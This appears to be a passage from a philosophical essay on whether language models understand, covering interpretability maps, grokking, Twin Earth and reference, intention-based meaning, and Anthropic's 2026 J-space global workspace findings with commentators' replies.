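Linear maps are convenient, and they also reveal quantities that the next layer can use directly, because each unit in that layer starts by computing a weighted sum. If recovering a quantity takes a long non-linear calculation, the next layer may have no way to use it. Several later layers together can do non-linear calculations, however, so this argument for linear maps is incomplete. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a non-linear way that a linear map would miss.

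Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear maps for a different reason. Linear maps became more successful as a language model learned the sentence task, while the most flexible maps succeeded from the start. But the researchers admitted that they couldn't formally justify this intuition.

Tests on new inputs have a better justification. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they argue that not all of these implementations explain what the network does. In their example, a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, either sameness or difference. If the child has a general method, it should also work when arrows replace the faces. A good explanation should predict such cases, because we want to know what a system will do in situations nobody has tried.

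Such a test proves more when its inputs differ more from those used in training. The map that found a false carry variable also succeeded on sums left out of its training. Unfamiliar names were a harder test for the maps in the sentence task, just as new rules were harder for the counter players than a familiar pile.

Predictions about errors can also test an explanation. If a network's internal state wrongly marks two faces as the same, the algorithm predicts a particular wrong answer. A map trained only on problems the network solves was not fitted to its mistakes, so correctly predicting a mistake is good evidence for the explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard report a related result by Huang and colleagues, who located variables in language models using only linear maps. These variables helped predict the models' behavior on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish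 lira instead of Canadian dollars.

A preference for simple explanations is harder to defend. Méloux and colleagues ask why researchers should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the preference some support by citing evidence that networks which generalize well tend to learn compact procedures. This evidence makes simple algorithms more plausible in general, but it doesn't show that a particular network uses the simplest one.

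The choice of maps affects the replacement argument much as the choice of grain does. If researchers allow any map, they can easily show that a network does the same job as Player A, the searching player in the counter game. But then it is implausible that doing the same job is enough for planning, since the map rather than the network may be making all the comparisons.

Taufeeque and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty with the Sokoban network, because they traced its steps in the network's own learned weights and not in a map trained to find them.

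## 2023 to 2026: whether language models understand

Researchers roughly agree on which steps in a network would count as search, but they agree much less on what would count as understanding. Philosophers writing about language models since 2023 disagree about whether a functionally equivalent replacement would have to preserve a system's overall behaviour, its internal representations, or its connection with the things its words are about.

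### Starting from what the model does

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask what the capital of France is. They then use ordinary connections between mental states to argue that it has others. For example, they infer from its answering a question that it knows something, and from its knowing something that it has beliefs. They continue in this way until they have attributed desires and intentions to ChatGPT too.

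This resembles the stronger reading of Turing's test, but Cappelen and Dever say they are not functionalists. They treat behaviour as evidence of understanding and do not define understanding by it. A replacement that kept all of a model's behaviour would keep all of this evidence. But Block's table of conversations would also answer the question about France. Cappelen and Dever could say that good evidence misleads us about the table, but they would have to look inside it to explain why. That is awkward, because they also argue that studying a model's internal computations can't help us discover its mental states.

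Cappelen and Dever's criticism of the opposite view is more convincing. Sceptics often describe how language models work and conclude that they don't understand anything, as when Gary Marcus called them "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic can add the premise that text prediction explains everything a model does, but Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

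A sceptic could avoid this dilemma by listing what a model does in neutral terms, such as which words it writes and which mistakes it makes, and showing that a very shallow mechanism accounts for all of it. We know how Block's table works, and that is why most people deny that it thinks. So some mechanisms would rule out mental states, although describing a mechanism doesn't by itself rule them out.

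Cappelen and Dever also object to sceptics who cite models' mistakes. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to deny that we have minds just because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. This is a fair reply to the claim that models understand nothing, but mistakes can still reveal what a system has failed to understand, as children's subtraction errors do.

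The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein look for internal representations and stable dispositions to act, not only good conversation. The second requirement would exclude a model that recommends saving money when a question is polite and spending it when the same question is rude. Such a model might represent both options well but have no settled preference. On this view, a replacement for a system has to preserve what the system represents and how those representations guide its choices in different situations.

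### Three kinds of connection inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each depending on a different kind of connection inside the model.

Understanding a concept involves connecting the different ways one thing can appear. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model was given text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language and however the bridge was described, or a picture of it. The feature was most active only for that bridge, so it did not represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude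 answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is more than a by-product, because it controls what the model writes. Yetman's conditions for representation require a causal role of this kind. But as in the rhyme studies, suppressing the feature would be a better test of what the model usually relies on.

State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of replies to a paper from Anthropic. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it combines "Michael" and "Jordan" and uses the result to retrieve facts about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before it has any information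 about which one it will need.

Nanda compares this to a database. It is retrieval, but unlike a row in Block's table, a stored link between Jordan and basketball can help with any sentence that depends on it. A language model that Adam Karvonen trained on chess games in text notation provides evidence that models can track changes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mention in the same set of replies that this model contains a detailed encoding of the board. The position changes with every move, so the encoding has to change too.

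Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz cite a phenomenon called grokking. Suppose a network is trained to add hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, using 100 of the 144 possible sums. For a long time it gets those 100 right and most of the other 44 wrong, much as a lookup table would. After more training on the same 100, it quickly starts to get the others right. When real networks grok, they typically also become simpler by several measures, which suggests that a compact procedure has replaced the stored examples.

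Grokking is like turning Player B from the counter game into Player C. But a network that has grokked clock addition may, like C, apply its rule without understanding why it works, so the term "principled understanding" could overstate the evidence. Researchers have studied grokking mainly in small networks trained on narrow tasks. Their results show what training can produce, but not how often large language models contain such procedures.

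Beckmann and Queloz expect these mechanisms to exist alongside cruder ones in the same model, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two methods to add 36 and 59. They therefore ask which mechanism performs a given task, rather than whether language models in general understand. Whether a replacement preserves understanding would then also depend on the task.

### The same network on two planets

All of these kinds of understanding concern what happens inside a model. In 1975 Putnam gave a reason to think this can't determine what its words mean. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Yet "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even when the speakers were exactly alike.

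To adapt the case to language models, suppose the inhabitants of both planets had written exactly the same books by 1750, and engineers on each planet later train a model on their own planet's copies. If the engineers use the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the two models will be identical, and any intervention will have the same effect on both. But if their words refer to anything, "water" refers to H₂O when the first model writes it and to XYZ when the second does. No comparison of their internal workings, however detailed, could reveal this difference. The models are closer duplicates than Putnam's speakers, whose bodies contained different liquids.

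Step 3 of the replacement argument is therefore false for reference if the swap preserves only what is inside the system. Chalmers had already made an exception for states that depend on the environment. But Twin Earth doesn't show that either model fails to understand, since both might understand equally well while their words refer to different things. To show that language models understand nothing, a critic has to argue that the models' connection with the world is too weak for their words to refer to anything.

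Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued similarly in 2020 that a language model cannot intend to refer to bats or briefcases, because it has had no contact of its own with them. One reply is that people often borrow reference from others. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but we can refer to him because we use his name as the people we learned it from did, in a chain that goes back to people who knew him. A model might likewise refer to things by using words as the people who wrote its training text did.

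Another reply is that training on human text is a causal connection with the world. People saw the Golden Gate Bridge and wrote about it, and what they wrote helped to produce the feature in Claude. If the bridge had been grey, they would have described it differently, and so would Claude. This connection is indirect, but it explains why the two models' words would refer to different liquids, since one model's training text comes from people who drank H₂O and the other's from people who drank XYZ. The feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responded to pictures, so it is no longer true that all such models work only with text.

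A different objection is that representation depends on a system's history. On some accounts, a state represents the bridge only if that is its function, and it gets that function because past selection favoured its effects. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training is this kind of selection. It gives a model's internal states functions, so some uses of them can be called mistakes, such as when Claude took itself for a bridge. An exact copy of Claude's weights produced by a cosmic accident would have no such history, so on this account its states would represent nothing, even though it would answer every question as Claude does. Someone who thinks understanding is the ability to use information would say that the copy understands as much as Claude does.

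### Bats, boots and intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. They claim that language models don't have the right intentions, so what the models write has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Suppose Sita sees something in the window, believes it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what Sita said is false, although it would be true on her listeners' interpretation. Her intention therefore seems to determine what "bat" means here.

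They then extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous in this way. Sounds and letters mean nothing in themselves, and the conventions that give them meaning vary. In Canada a boot is something to wear, while in Britain it can also be a car's storage space. If Sita says there is something in the boot, her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. But intentions have limits. She can't mean the storage space if she is in Toronto and has no reason to expect her listeners to realize that she means it.

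Borrowed reference doesn't fully answer this argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant. When she later reports that someone said a bat is stuck in the window, her word "bat" means whatever that one speaker intended. But a language model that writes a new sentence about a bat has learned the word from a huge number of people, some of whom meant the animal and some the equipment.

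However, the conversation often settles what a model's word means. If a user asks in British English how to pack a car and the model recommends the boot, it is natural to say that "boot" means what it would if the user had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave some room for this in discussing the word "tall", by setting aside cases in which the meaning of a model's output depends on the user's prompt. Much of what chatbots write answers a prompt, so the exception could be large.

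Their second premise also depends on what goes on inside models. A model might have one feature for the animal called a bat and another for the baseball bat. Researchers could check which feature was active when the model wrote "bat", and whether changing it changed how the story continued, for example from wings to a baseball game. Such a feature would serve part of the function of Sita's intention. It might still not be an intention, because Sita also wants her listeners to recognize what she means, and a feature for a flying animal doesn't include that wish.

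Hattiangadi and Schoubye still accept that language models' outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. Their argument is mainly about those outputs. A person who never speaks can understand a great deal, so even if a model's outputs were meaningless, it would take further argument to show that the model understands nothing.

### A workspace in Claude

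*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that language models have something like the shared workspace described in global workspace theory. According to this theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialized processes in the brain work in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces a claim about Claude by contrasting a plan to go shopping, which people can describe, with the way their brains adjust their posture, which they are unaware of.

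They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they measured how much a small change in internal activity would make the model more likely to output that token, either immediately or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gave them one direction of activity per token in each layer. The J-space, which they named after the Jacobian matrix used in the calculation, is the set of states a model can form by combining a few of these directions.

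In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-space contained "soccer" just before Claude answered "Soccer", and when they replaced it with "rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". Some link with Claude's answers was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the J-space directions for their effect on words. But they also divided concept representations found by another method into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping it put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger outside part.

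The directions also affected reasoning, which the method had not guaranteed. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represented "spider" without writing the word. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70 per cent of 50 such problems for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another test, they swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. Such swaps were less reliable across a wider range of concepts, working in 76 of 192 trials, and were least reliable for number words.

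The France experiment is better evidence of conceptual understanding than the experiment in which Claude claimed to be a bridge. A single representation supplied the right information for several different questions, and the researchers did not have to raise it to ten times its normal maximum, as in the bridge experiment.

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude could also still classify text and answer many multiple-choice questions when the researchers suppressed the most active directions at each point, though heavy suppression reduced its accuracy on two-step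 problems to almost zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the functions of a human workspace but only some of its structure. They found no clearly separate processors competing for access, and information spreads through the model in a single pass, whereas the theory describes recurrent loops in the brain. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

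This is a claim of equivalence at a coarse grain, which doesn't require Claude and a person to follow the same steps or have the same causal topology. It covers more than outputs, since the researchers intervened on internal states and found that these states played particular roles. A functionalist who defines understanding by a few broad roles, such as making a concept available for many purposes, could accept this as evidence that Claude understands, while one who requires the detailed organization of a human mind could accept every result and remain unconvinced.

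### How the commentators responded

Nanda contributed to a set of replies that Anthropic had invited. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, called the finding a landmark in research on consciousness, but they also listed differences between Claude and humans. The J-space holds about 25 active words at a time, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, although later analyses suggested the words formed only about six coherent ideas. Claude also has no body, and a conversation does not change its long-term connections. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team and suggested experiments, so they were not entirely independent.

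The most useful distinction came from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, and that shared mechanisms control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream works as global workspace theory describes, connecting specialized modules and sending the same information to all of them.

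They found strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. Some representations may be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups may be largely unrelated. The method would still put both in the J-space because both affect words. On the third claim, they noted that the paper doesn't show that language models have the kind of modules the theory requires.

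Nanda repeated the core experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and was convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He considered a simpler explanation of the swaps. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might add a general "Frenchness" to a direction for capital cities without first identifying France. He thought this unlikely, because Anthropic had found that swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer. But in some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well. He expressed no strong opinion on whether the working memory resembles a global workspace.

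Erik Hoel was much more critical in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, where he also suggested that seeming to have a conscious AI helps a company attract staff and customers. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel objected that open models analysed with Anthropic's own code show no clear division into sensory, workspace and motor layers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Nanda's replication, which confirmed that the working memory exists, because Nanda doubted some of the paper's detailed claims about its structure and thought some might not hold for other models.

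### Disagreements that more facts would not settle

Some of these disputes would end if everyone knew enough about the models. One is whether the available representations form a single stream. Researchers could look for shared mechanisms that handle nearly all of these representations, and check whether what is already in the stream affects what enters next. Other factual questions are whether a model has separate states for the two kinds of bat and uses them, and whether a wrong answer means that the model has no general procedure for a problem or that a cruder one has overridden it.

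Other disputes would continue even after the facts were settled. Everyone can agree that the models on Earth and Twin Earth have identical weights and were trained on texts from different planets. Whether they understand the same thing by "water" depends on whether reference counts as part of understanding. Similarly, two people who accept all the results about France and China may still disagree about whether a model understands, because one uses "understand" only for beings that have experiences.

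Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise involves both kinds of dispute. Researchers can find out by experiment what controls a model's use of "bat", but not whether a state must include a wish to communicate to count as an intention.

The choice of meaning can still matter in practice. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with an unfamiliar problem needs to know whether it has a general procedure, and whether it has experiences makes little difference. Someone deciding whether a model has lied has to ask about its intentions. Both might ask whether the model understood what it wrote, and the right answer could be yes for one and no for the other.
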